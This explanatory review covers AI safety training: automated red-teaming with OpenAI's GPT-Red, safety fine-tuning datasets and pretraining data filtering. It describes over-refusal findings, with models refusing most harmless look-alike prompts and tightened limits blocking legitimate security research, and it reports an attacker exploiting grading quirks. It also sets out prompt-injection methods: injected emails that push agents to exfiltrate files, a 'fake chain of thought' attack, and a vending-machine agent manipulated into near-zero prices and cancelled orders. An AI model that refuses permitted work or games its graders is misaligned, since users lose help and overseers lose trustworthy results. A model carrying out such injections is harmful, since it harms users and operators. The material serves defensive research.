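Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to keep the attacker's choice of tokens more random. A bonus for randomness added some variety, such as scenarios involving documentaries and training courses, but most attacks still put the request inside a fictional or professional scenario, and the attacker's success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The other technique changed almost nothing. Both techniques act on individual tokens, but the attacker's habit is to repeat a strategy, so they suggest rewarding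 new strategies directly or training against a varied pool of defenders.

### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI has used such a pool in GPT-Red, an attacking model it announced in July 2026. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues, who built GPT-Red, call this the largest published safety training run. Bullwinkel and colleagues, by comparison, ran their experiments on four A100 chips.

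GPT-Red mainly attacks agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor. In an indirect prompt injection, the malicious text is in something the agent reads. The researchers also study direct prompt injections, in which a message in the conversation is meant to override higher-priority instructions. For example, a user might try to make a shop's chatbot reveal a PIN that the shop told it to keep secret.

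The researchers limit what the attacker can do so that its attacks resemble real ones. In an indirect injection, the attacker can change one tool result or a few unimportant files, but not the user's own instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will alter. It can also send the target a limited number of test attacks, and sometimes receives a full record of the target's responses. That record often includes the target's token probabilities, which is more than most outsiders could get from a deployed system.

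Suppose the task is to summarise the day's emails. One round of self-play then goes like this:

1. The training program picks the task, a set of files and one of the defending models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as the body of one email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the agent to send a private file to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red writes a draft, tests it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time, and the program discards the test runs.
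4. Automatic checks and judge models decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program puts the attack into the email, and the defender carries on from the point where it reads it.
6. GPT-Red earns reward if the agent sends the file. The defender earns reward if it ignores the instruction and still summarises the emails.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

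The testing in step 3 makes attacks considerably stronger. In a separate experiment with an attacker that had no special training, revising one attack after each result worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

The two rewards in step 6 aren't exact opposites. A defender that stops work as soon as it sees anything suspicious defeats the attack but earns no reward, because it doesn't finish the summary. The training therefore somewhat discourages over-refusal. For many direct injections, by contrast, one side succeeds exactly when the other fails, and a program can check whether the defender kept to its instructions.

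The validity checks matter because an attacker trained on reward will exploit any loophole in the rules. It might rewrite a part of the search tool's output that no website owner controls. The checks can also require an attack to stay under a length limit or keep the format of the tool result it replaces. Training on ordinary jailbreaks adds two filters. One rejects an attack that already contains the forbidden material and only asks for it to be translated or reworded, since the answer would tell the user nothing new. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. Even so, earlier versions learned to write some attacks that relied on ambiguous instructions or quirks of the grading program.

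In early runs with only one defender, the attackers settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as Microsoft's did. Adding defenders with different strengths helped because no single trick worked on all of them, so the attacker had to look for each one's weak point. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks it found for one model on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacks were tailored to their targets.

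They also tested whether the attacker needs to learn. They trained a smaller GPT-5 model to resist direct injections from a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could test its drafts, or an attacker trained by self-play. The defender's resistance to held-out attacks rose fastest and furthest with the trained attacker. Wen and colleagues had found no such advantage on WildJailbreak, so the benefit may depend on the type of attack or on how well the attacker trains.

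### GPT-Red compared with human attackers

OpenAI reran scenarios from a 2025 contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents through prompt injection, with GPT-Red as the attacker and GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red hadn't been trained on the contest's scenarios or goals. According to OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

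Part of that lead comes from testing draft attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, with no attack training, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack and clearly better when it could query the target. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would never consider, and the contest couldn't measure this because it set the scenarios in advance.

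GPT-Red also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that its developers hadn't seen before, which they named the fake chain of thought. The injected text imitates the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning, and the target treats it as its own reasoning. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that a second team, unconnected with OpenAI, found a very similar attack at around the same time, although OpenAI says GPT-Red found it first. This is a good sign for the method, because it means the attacker found a weakness that people would also find and use.

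### What GPT-5.6 gained

After OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, it had the model write prompt injections and mixed them into the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, which was released in July 2026. GPT-5.6 wasn't one of the defenders trained alongside GPT-Red. Weaker versions of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

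Wallace and colleagues ran a set of GPT-Red's attacks repeatedly against a defending model and ranked them by how often they worked. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half, so that the test would be harder than the training. They also kept one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents out of training.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks resisted (%) |
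|---|---|
| Held-out sets of indirect injections (stronger half, unseen datasets, coding agents) | just over 50 to 89, depending on the set |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the contest scenarios | over 96 |
| Attacks that people wrote for the contest | 100 |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 95.9 |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 99.95 |

The first row is the most informative because the researchers chose those tests to differ from the training. GPT-5.6 still failed almost half the time on the hardest set, though Wallace and colleagues attribute some failures to wrong labels and ambiguous tasks. GPT-5.6 scored much higher on direct injections, which shows how thoroughly it had learned to handle the attacker that helped train it.

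In the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. The 84% against GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios rather than attempts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. An attacker who can keep trying will break more than 4% of scenarios. But the test left out the extra safeguards that surround OpenAI's products, which would make a real attack harder.

GPT-5.6 also did far better than earlier models on identical tests. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the fake chain-of-thought attacks. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that a set of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 and less than 23% on GPT-5.6. But these models differ in more than their adversarial training, so the comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. The controlled experiment with three attackers isolates that effect better, but it used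 a smaller model and only direct injections.

OpenAI says that general capabilities were unaffected and that it tested for over-refusal with tasks designed to detect it. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives figures. The defender's reward for finishing its original task makes the claim plausible for prompt injections. That reward is less reassuring for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which some of the smaller models refused more often after adversarial training.

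All of these results come from OpenAI, which doesn't plan to release GPT-Red, so outside researchers can't repeat the main tests. GPT-Red wrote the training attacks and most of the test attacks. Holding back the stronger half from training shows that GPT-5.6 can resist better attacks by the same attacker, but a different attacker may use methods that GPT-Red doesn't. The human-written contest attacks are an independent check, but an easy one by now, since they date from 2025 and succeeded in only 13% of scenarios even against GPT-5.1.

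GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. MIT Technology Review describes it as weak at back-and-forth attacks, which human attackers would find easy. OpenAI still employs human red-teamers, and sometimes asks GPT-Red for every variation on an attack that a person invented. Jessica Ji, who works on AI security at Georgetown University, told the magazine that the results look very promising and that it would help to know where human testing is most needed.

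### Later models

Wallace and colleagues hope for a cycle in which each more robust model trains a stronger attacker, which then makes the next model more robust. The evidence from OpenAI's later releases is mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 in its July announcement.

Two months later, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI's system card, as thezvi quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the company then adjusted the point at which both models refuse high-risk requests. Results for the released models therefore reflect that change and OpenAI's other safeguards as well as adversarial training, so they can't show the effect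 of the training alone.

This setback concerns jailbreaks, which GPT-Red had less training in than prompt injections, so it doesn't contradict GPT-5.6's results. But it shows that robustness can fall from one release to the next. OpenAI also tightened its default limits on cybersecurity help because the new models are better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Infobae, the company acknowledges that the tighter limits block some legitimate security research and leave both models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work.

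## Choosing examples that teach when to refuse and when to help

A trained attacker can keep supplying new prompts, but the defending model also needs to learn which prompts to refuse and what to write instead. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns this from a safety fine-tuning set, a collection of prompts with example answers that developers usually mix into a larger body of ordinary instructions. Developers must decide which harms to cover, how difficult the prompts should be, what a good answer looks like, and how many harmless but harmful-looking prompts to include.

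### How few examples are enough

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how much safety data a model needs. They randomly sampled 2,000 questions from the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had published. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe answer, usually a refusal, and then reviewed the answers by hand. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 of these examples.

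Without safety examples in its training data, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harm scores began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the model scored 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 examples. But the model trained on 2,000 examples mishandled more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, such as questions about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few harmless prompts of this kind.

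The phrasing of the training prompts also mattered. Models trained on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" were more likely to obey harmful instructions than models trained on instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house". Andriushchenko and Flammarion later found a similar gap with the past tense.

These tests used direct requests, not jailbreaks, so they show only that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) builds on this result with 1,800 general examples and 200 safety examples chosen to cover the different categories of harmful content.

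### The four parts of WildJailbreak

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a four-part dataset of about 262,000 prompts and answers that also covers disguised requests. The example requests below are not from the dataset.

| Part | Pairs | Example request | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 50,050 | How can I read my flatmate's messages without her knowing? | Declines |
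| Plain, harmless | 50,050 | How can I stop my flatmate reading my messages? | Helps |
| Adversarial, harmful | 82,728 | Write a spy scene in which the hero explains exactly how he secretly reads his flatmate's messages. | Declines |
| Adversarial, harmless | 78,706 | Write a spy scene in which the hero explains how he keeps his own messages private. | Writes the scene |

GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts and GPT-3.5 answered them. For the adversarial parts, the researchers searched real chat logs and found about 5,700 distinct tactics that users had tried to get round a model's refusals. A language model then rewrote each plain harmful prompt using two to seven of these tactics. Filters removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. The researchers disguised the harmless prompts in a similar way.

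To see what each part contributes, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak.

| Safety data added | Plain HarmBench requests, attack success (%) | Adversarial harmful prompts, attack success (%) | Adversarial harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| All four parts | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
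| Harmful parts only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 | 10.0 |
| Plain parts only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial parts only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

Training on plain harmful requests did little against disguised ones. Training on disguised requests helped with plain ones, but a fifth of the plain requests still succeeded. Without harmless examples in training, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The effect on XSTest was much smaller, so on these tests the harmless jailbreak-like prompts mattered most for preventing over-refusal.

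The two adversarial columns are an easy test because their held-out prompts come from the same pipeline as the training data. DAN prompts, the handwritten role-play jailbreaks, come from a different source. They succeeded 66.0% of the time without safety data and 14.0% with all four parts.

Training on just 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made the model considerably safer. The researchers needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary examples, to get satisfactory answers more than 95% of the time, averaged over harmful and harmless prompts. That is far more than Bianchi and colleagues needed, probably because this model was also tested on disguised requests.

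### Training on the prompts a model finds hardest

Many prompts in a large safety set teach a model nothing because it already refuses them. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested whether a much smaller set would work if it held only prompts that are difficult for the model. They used the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which both already had safety training.

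They took 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and had the model answer each one 64 times. Three judge models voted on every answer, and a prompt's difficulty was the share of its answers that at least two judges called harmful:

$$\text{difficulty}(p) = \frac{\text{harmful answers to } p}{64}$$

If 16 of the 64 answers were harmful, for example, the difficulty was 0.25. About half of the prompts never produced a harmful answer, so the researchers dropped them. They also dropped those that always did (five for the 8B model and eight for the 3B), because there was no safe answer to train on. This left 2,388 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B. For each prompt, they randomly picked one of the model's own safe answers as the training target.

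They then trained on the hardest half of the prompts. Most of the easier half had worked in at most three of 64 tries, so there was little to learn from them. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on a random half of the same prompts or on ordinary harmless requests. They also tried alternating each set of harmful prompts with an equal number of adversarial harmless ones, using answers in which the model had helped.

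Attack success in the table is measured on held-out WildJailbreak prompts, with one answer per prompt. "Look-alikes" are harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The two figures for them come from the WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix test sets.

| Model and training data | Attack success (%) | Look-alikes refused (%) | Ordinary harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none added | 11.5 | 22.4 and 20.2 | 4.5 |
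| Ordinary harmless requests | 12.8 | 32.4 and 28.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 and 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 and 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half plus look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 and 51.2 | 14.3 |
| Random half plus look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 and 39.8 | 16.7 |
| 3B, none added | 20.1 | 14.3 and 21.8 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary harmless requests | 11.8 | 17.6 and 28.1 | 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 1.1 | 90.0 and 94.1 | 55.1 |
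| Random half | 0.9 | 91.4 and 92.3 | 43.5 |
| Hardest half plus look-alikes | 3.4 | 66.2 and 72.5 | 19.0 |
| Random half plus look-alikes | 6.8 | 52.4 and 54.5 | 13.7 |

Training on harmful prompts alone cut attack success to 1–3%, but it raised refusals of harmless look-alikes from 14–22% to 74–94%. The models had learned to refuse almost anything that looked like a jailbreak. Adding look-alikes to the training data lowered those refusals to 30–51% on the 8B model and 52–72% on the 3B model, but raised attack success by 2 to 6 percentage points.

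The mixed sets are probably better for most uses, but more attacks succeed with them than with the unmixed set, so they are not the strictly better trade-offs that Gupta and colleagues describe. A developer who cares only about preventing harmful answers would still choose the unmixed set.

The control models, trained on ordinary harmless requests, show that fine-tuning by itself caused only a small part of the over-refusal. They also complicate the result for the 3B model, whose attack success rate fell from 20.1% to 11.8% with no harmful prompts in the training. On ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, the same kind of training raised the 8B model's attack success rate from 1.1% to 6.8%, a small example of later fine-tuning eroding safety.

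Choosing the hardest prompts did not consistently help in the unmixed sets, where almost no attacks succeeded anyway. In the mixed sets, it led to 35 to 50% fewer successful attacks than choosing a random half, but the model refused 11 to 19 percentage points more of the look-alikes. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a random half, which includes easier attacks, teaches the model finer distinctions.

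Their best mixed model refused far more look-alikes than the Llama 2 model trained on all four parts of WildJailbreak, which refused 1.6%. Their model may have trained on too few adversarial harmless prompts, roughly 1,200 compared with about 50,000 for the Llama 2 model. The two experiments also used different starting models and judges. Gupta and colleagues tested only Llama models, and they chose the halfway cut-off after looking at how difficulty was distributed. Their method still needs a curated dataset, because it selects prompts from WildJailbreak.

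### Matching the harmless prompts to the harmful ones

Ordinary instructions make up most of a typical fine-tuning mix, yet they often fail to prevent over-refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the harmless content in harmful prompts. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents also mentions an office and a cabinet, and asks for instructions. Training the model to refuse the whole request can teach it to associate these harmless elements with refusal too.

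To test the explanation, the researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from training prompts while keeping everything else. The filing-cabinet request, for example, became one about getting documents out legally. A version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed rejected 3.6% of these cleaned prompts before safety training and all of them after training on harmful prompts alone. It still rejected 71.4% when ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset had 80% of the weight in the training loss. The rate fell to 45.4% when the cleaned prompts were reworded to be less like the originals.

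Xue and colleagues then used cleaned prompts as the harmless part of the training set. With about 22,000 Alpaca examples, the model refused 95.8% of school maths problems and 99.9% of a hard set of safe OR-Bench requests. With 248 cleaned prompts, it refused 1.0% of the maths problems and 59.2% of the OR-Bench requests. Attack success on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, was 85.7% before safety training, 1.4% after training with Alpaca and 8.0% after training with the cleaned prompts. These scores come from searching for refusal phrases, which is a crude measure, but its crudeness can't explain such a large difference on maths problems.

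So a few hundred well-matched harmless prompts can reduce unnecessary refusals more than thousands of unrelated ones, though the model still refused over three times as many of the OR-Bench requests as it had before safety training. *FalseReject* (2025) provides 16,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, across 44 categories, and reports that training on them also reduces unnecessary refusals.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model both for exploring harmful lines of thought when useful and for ending with a safe answer. This reduced refusals of ambiguous prompts. The paper acknowledges that other kinds of exploratory reasoning may work better.

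### What the example answers should contain

A harmful prompt is useful for training only if its answer shows the behaviour the developers want, and in some public datasets the answers don't. The WildJailbreak paper reports that some answers in a popular training mix began with a refusal and then gave the harmful help. It also reports that attack success on HarmBench rose from 59.1% to 66.0% when several existing safety datasets were added to ordinary data.

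They suggest that the datasets were made for a different purpose. In preference data, the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one. In an example from Bianchi and colleagues, someone asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a shop, and the assistant says it isn't familiar with stealing shop items. That reply may be better than giving advice, but it is a poor model of a refusal. A chatbot trained partly on that dataset often told users it didn't understand their harmful questions.

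Even well-written refusals can cause trouble if they all start the same way. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split example refusals into the stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons that follow. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals.

The model helped with 39% of harmless XSTest prompts with both the stock sentence and the reasons, 71% with the reasons alone, and 80% when the reasons named the particular act requested. Compliance with harmful requests from one test set stayed at 2% with the reasons alone and rose to 4% with the specific reasons. On a second set, it rose from 2% to 6% with the reasons alone and to 5% with the specific reasons. Average success on four collections that include jailbreaks barely changed, at 21% with the stock sentence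 and 20% without it.

Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening encourages the model to associate refusal with surface features of the prompt, such as the words "blow up", whereas an explanation requires attention to what is being blown up. Moving the stock sentence to the end of the answer also helped, raising compliance with the XSTest prompts to 60%. Three other base models showed the same pattern. The experiment doesn't test whether removing the stock sentence would help a finished chat model already trained on thousands of standard refusals.

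### More data or better data

Advice on fine-tuning often puts the quality of examples above their number. A study of Hausa, a language spoken by more than 200 million people in West Africa, partly tests this. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 10,000 English safety examples. People corrected 3,000 of the translations for grammar, meaning, tone and local relevance, and left the other 7,000 unchanged. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on either the corrected examples alone or all 10,000.

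In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, adding the uncorrected translations cut refusals of harmless prompts from 40.5% to 24.5% and raised the helpfulness score from 18% to 26%. The language of the refusals also improved, from 0.24 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop in refusals, 32 of the 200 test prompts, is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts.

They then continued with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training. Its loss for one pair of answers is

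$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_{\text{preferred}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of this stage, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here the extra data made almost no difference, and the model refused 11% of harmless prompts with either dataset. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this to the uncorrected pairs, which contrasted two safe answers of different quality, so the model could learn little from them about when to refuse.

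The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 5, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.51, even though the model has become less likely to write the preferred answer. This may be why refusal quality collapsed to between 0.02 and 0.04.

Lemofouet and colleagues interpret the 11% as a sign that DPO taught the model to refuse more precisely, but DPO may instead have undone most of what supervised fine-tuning had taught. The original model scored almost the same on every measure, with 9.6% false refusals and a refusal quality of 0.02. Its supposed refusals were mostly garbled Hausa, which the judge marked as safe because it contained no usable help, and the sample answers after DPO are garbled in the same way. The refusal rate on harmful prompts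 doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because it was 100% for every version, including the original.

The study shows that extra, noisier data can help supervised fine-tuning, but not that quantity matters more than quality. It did not test a model trained on the uncorrected examples alone, or one trained on 10,000 corrected examples. A single model, Gemini, scored all the answers, and it may judge Hausa less reliably than English.

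### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

Most of the datasets above teach models either to help or to refuse. This works badly for dual-use requests, which can have a good or a bad purpose. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how OpenAI's o3 model responded to two versions of the same technical question about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. It gave full details when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused outright when the wording was blunter.

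Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, is to judge the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model reasons about a written safety policy and then chooses between a direct answer, a general safe completion, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Under the policy, the model may describe common car-theft methods in broad terms but may not give help that would make a theft materially easier. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse.

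Reinforcement learning then scores each answer for helpfulness, $h$, and safety, $s$, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose detailed instructions score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation with safe alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the explanation. A helpful answer with a minor violation would get a reduced reward, not zero. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

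Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety on harmless and malicious prompts about the same. Safe answers to malicious prompts became more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and an answer with safety advice a higher score. Helpfulness gains on harmless and dual-use prompts were small.

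Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is better evidence than the automatic scores because the reviewers judged helpfulness for themselves.

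GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in much more than safety training. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers about dangerous biology, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the comparison between matched models, the safe-completion model's failures also tended to be milder. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

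A model can also combine refusal with safe completion. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse but adjusts its activations during generation so that the refusal includes an explanation and constructive alternatives.

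## Removing harmful text before pretraining

The fine-tuning methods described so far train a model to withhold knowledge without removing it. A new jailbreak can extract that knowledge, and anyone who can download the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities it never removes.

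Developers can instead remove dangerous text from the corpus, so that the model never learns its contents. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group EleutherAI of its own study, argues, for example, that a model with no knowledge of how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses.

This protection is harder to undo, but mistakes are also harder to correct, because fixing a faulty filter means repeating the pretraining.

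### How a filter works, and what it gets wrong

A typical filter has five steps:

1. A keyword screen searches every document for terms linked to the topic. This takes very little computation and clears most of the corpus.
2. A classifier reads the documents that the screen flagged and estimates how likely each one is to be harmful.
3. The developers choose a threshold. A lower one catches more harmful text but also more harmless text.
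4. They remove the documents above the threshold, or have a language model rewrite them.
5. They pretrain a model from scratch on the result. To measure the filter's effect, they also need a matching model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 1% are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly removes 2% of the rest. It removes 9,500 harmful documents and 19,800 harmless ones, and leaves 500 harmful ones in the corpus. The filter's recall, the share of harmful documents it catches, is 95%, but its precision, the share of removed documents that are harmful, is only 32%. Harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a 2% error rate among them produces more wrong removals than correct ones.

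A second classifier could check the 29,300 flagged documents. If it confirms 90% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones, the filter wrongly removes only 1,980 harmless documents, but 1,450 harmful ones stay in the corpus instead of 500. Which design is better depends on how much a model can learn from the remaining harmful documents, and the only way to find out is to train a model on them.

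The documents that a filter wrongly removes also tend to be similar to one another. A filter for text about biological weapons makes most of its mistakes on vaccine research and other medical writing, and a filter for offensive language can delete the ordinary speech of minority groups.

### Deep Ignorance

The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with different filters for text related to biological weapons. Each run took about five days on 128 H100 chips.

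The keyword screen used technical terms that a language model extracted from about 15,000 research papers on relevant topics, such as how viruses become more infectious. The final list had 6,178 terms, and the screen flagged any document with at least two of them. It flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. The strong filter removed all flagged documents. The weaker designs passed them to a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. They did this either throughout training or only for the last 50 billion tokens, which included more science. Building and running the most compute-intensive filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

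On a labelled test set, the keyword screen had 98% recall and 44% precision. Its precision on the real corpus was probably much lower, because over a third of the test documents were dangerous. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. If the classifier was roughly right at that threshold, about eight in nine of the documents that the strong filter removed were harmless. For their main experiments, the researchers set the threshold at about 0.01, because they preferred removing too much to missing something.

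O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing at random scores 25% on both versions.

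| Filter | Dangerous biology, options shown (%) | Dangerous biology, answers rated separately (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, with the classifier added at the end | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

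Filtering reduced the models' scores to about chance when they rated each answer separately. They still scored above chance when they could compare the options, which may reflect remaining knowledge or clues in the wording. General ability hardly changed. The keyword-only model lost 1.7 points on MMLU. The other two models had higher averages, but mostly because of a single reading test, so this is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

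Filtering showed its clearest advantage over fine-tuning when the researchers tried to teach the models the removed knowledge. They trained the finished models on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered topics for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred. The filtered models resisted this training better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breakers, with or without latent adversarial training. They were less robust than unfiltered models with both defences only when the attack perturbed a model's activations and the test showed the answer options. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers, but it taught the filtered models nothing about dangerous biology.

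O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and somebody who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the training data to be harder to get than the computing time. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous papers might require rarer expertise. It is still unknown how much such a collection would help an attacker.

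Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, because they could still read and reason about biology. Circuit breakers prevented the models from using the abstracts this way, and a filtered model with circuit breakers resisted more kinds of attack than either defence alone. But no combination of defences held when the model was fine-tuned and then given the questions with their abstracts.

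This gap is serious for an agent that can search the web if the dangerous material is easy to find, though the user could then also find it without the model. A company that keeps its weights private could even use the gap by giving vetted biologists a model connected to a restricted library and everyone else the same model without the library.

The team also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the last part of training. This didn't improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the test's vocabulary.

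### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic ran a similar experiment, covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of detecting dangerous documents, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They scored most of them by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

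$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The filter in the worked example, with a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.95, would have an F1 of 0.48. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, but running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much. The researchers instead used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier, which scored 0.94.

These scores did not predict well how the filters would perform. The test documents were synthetic answers to exam questions, which are easier to sort than web pages. When the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the small classifier's decisions, the model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without any filter. Claude's judgement was apparently less reliable on real documents.

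With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it measures only the part above the 25% that guessing would score:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

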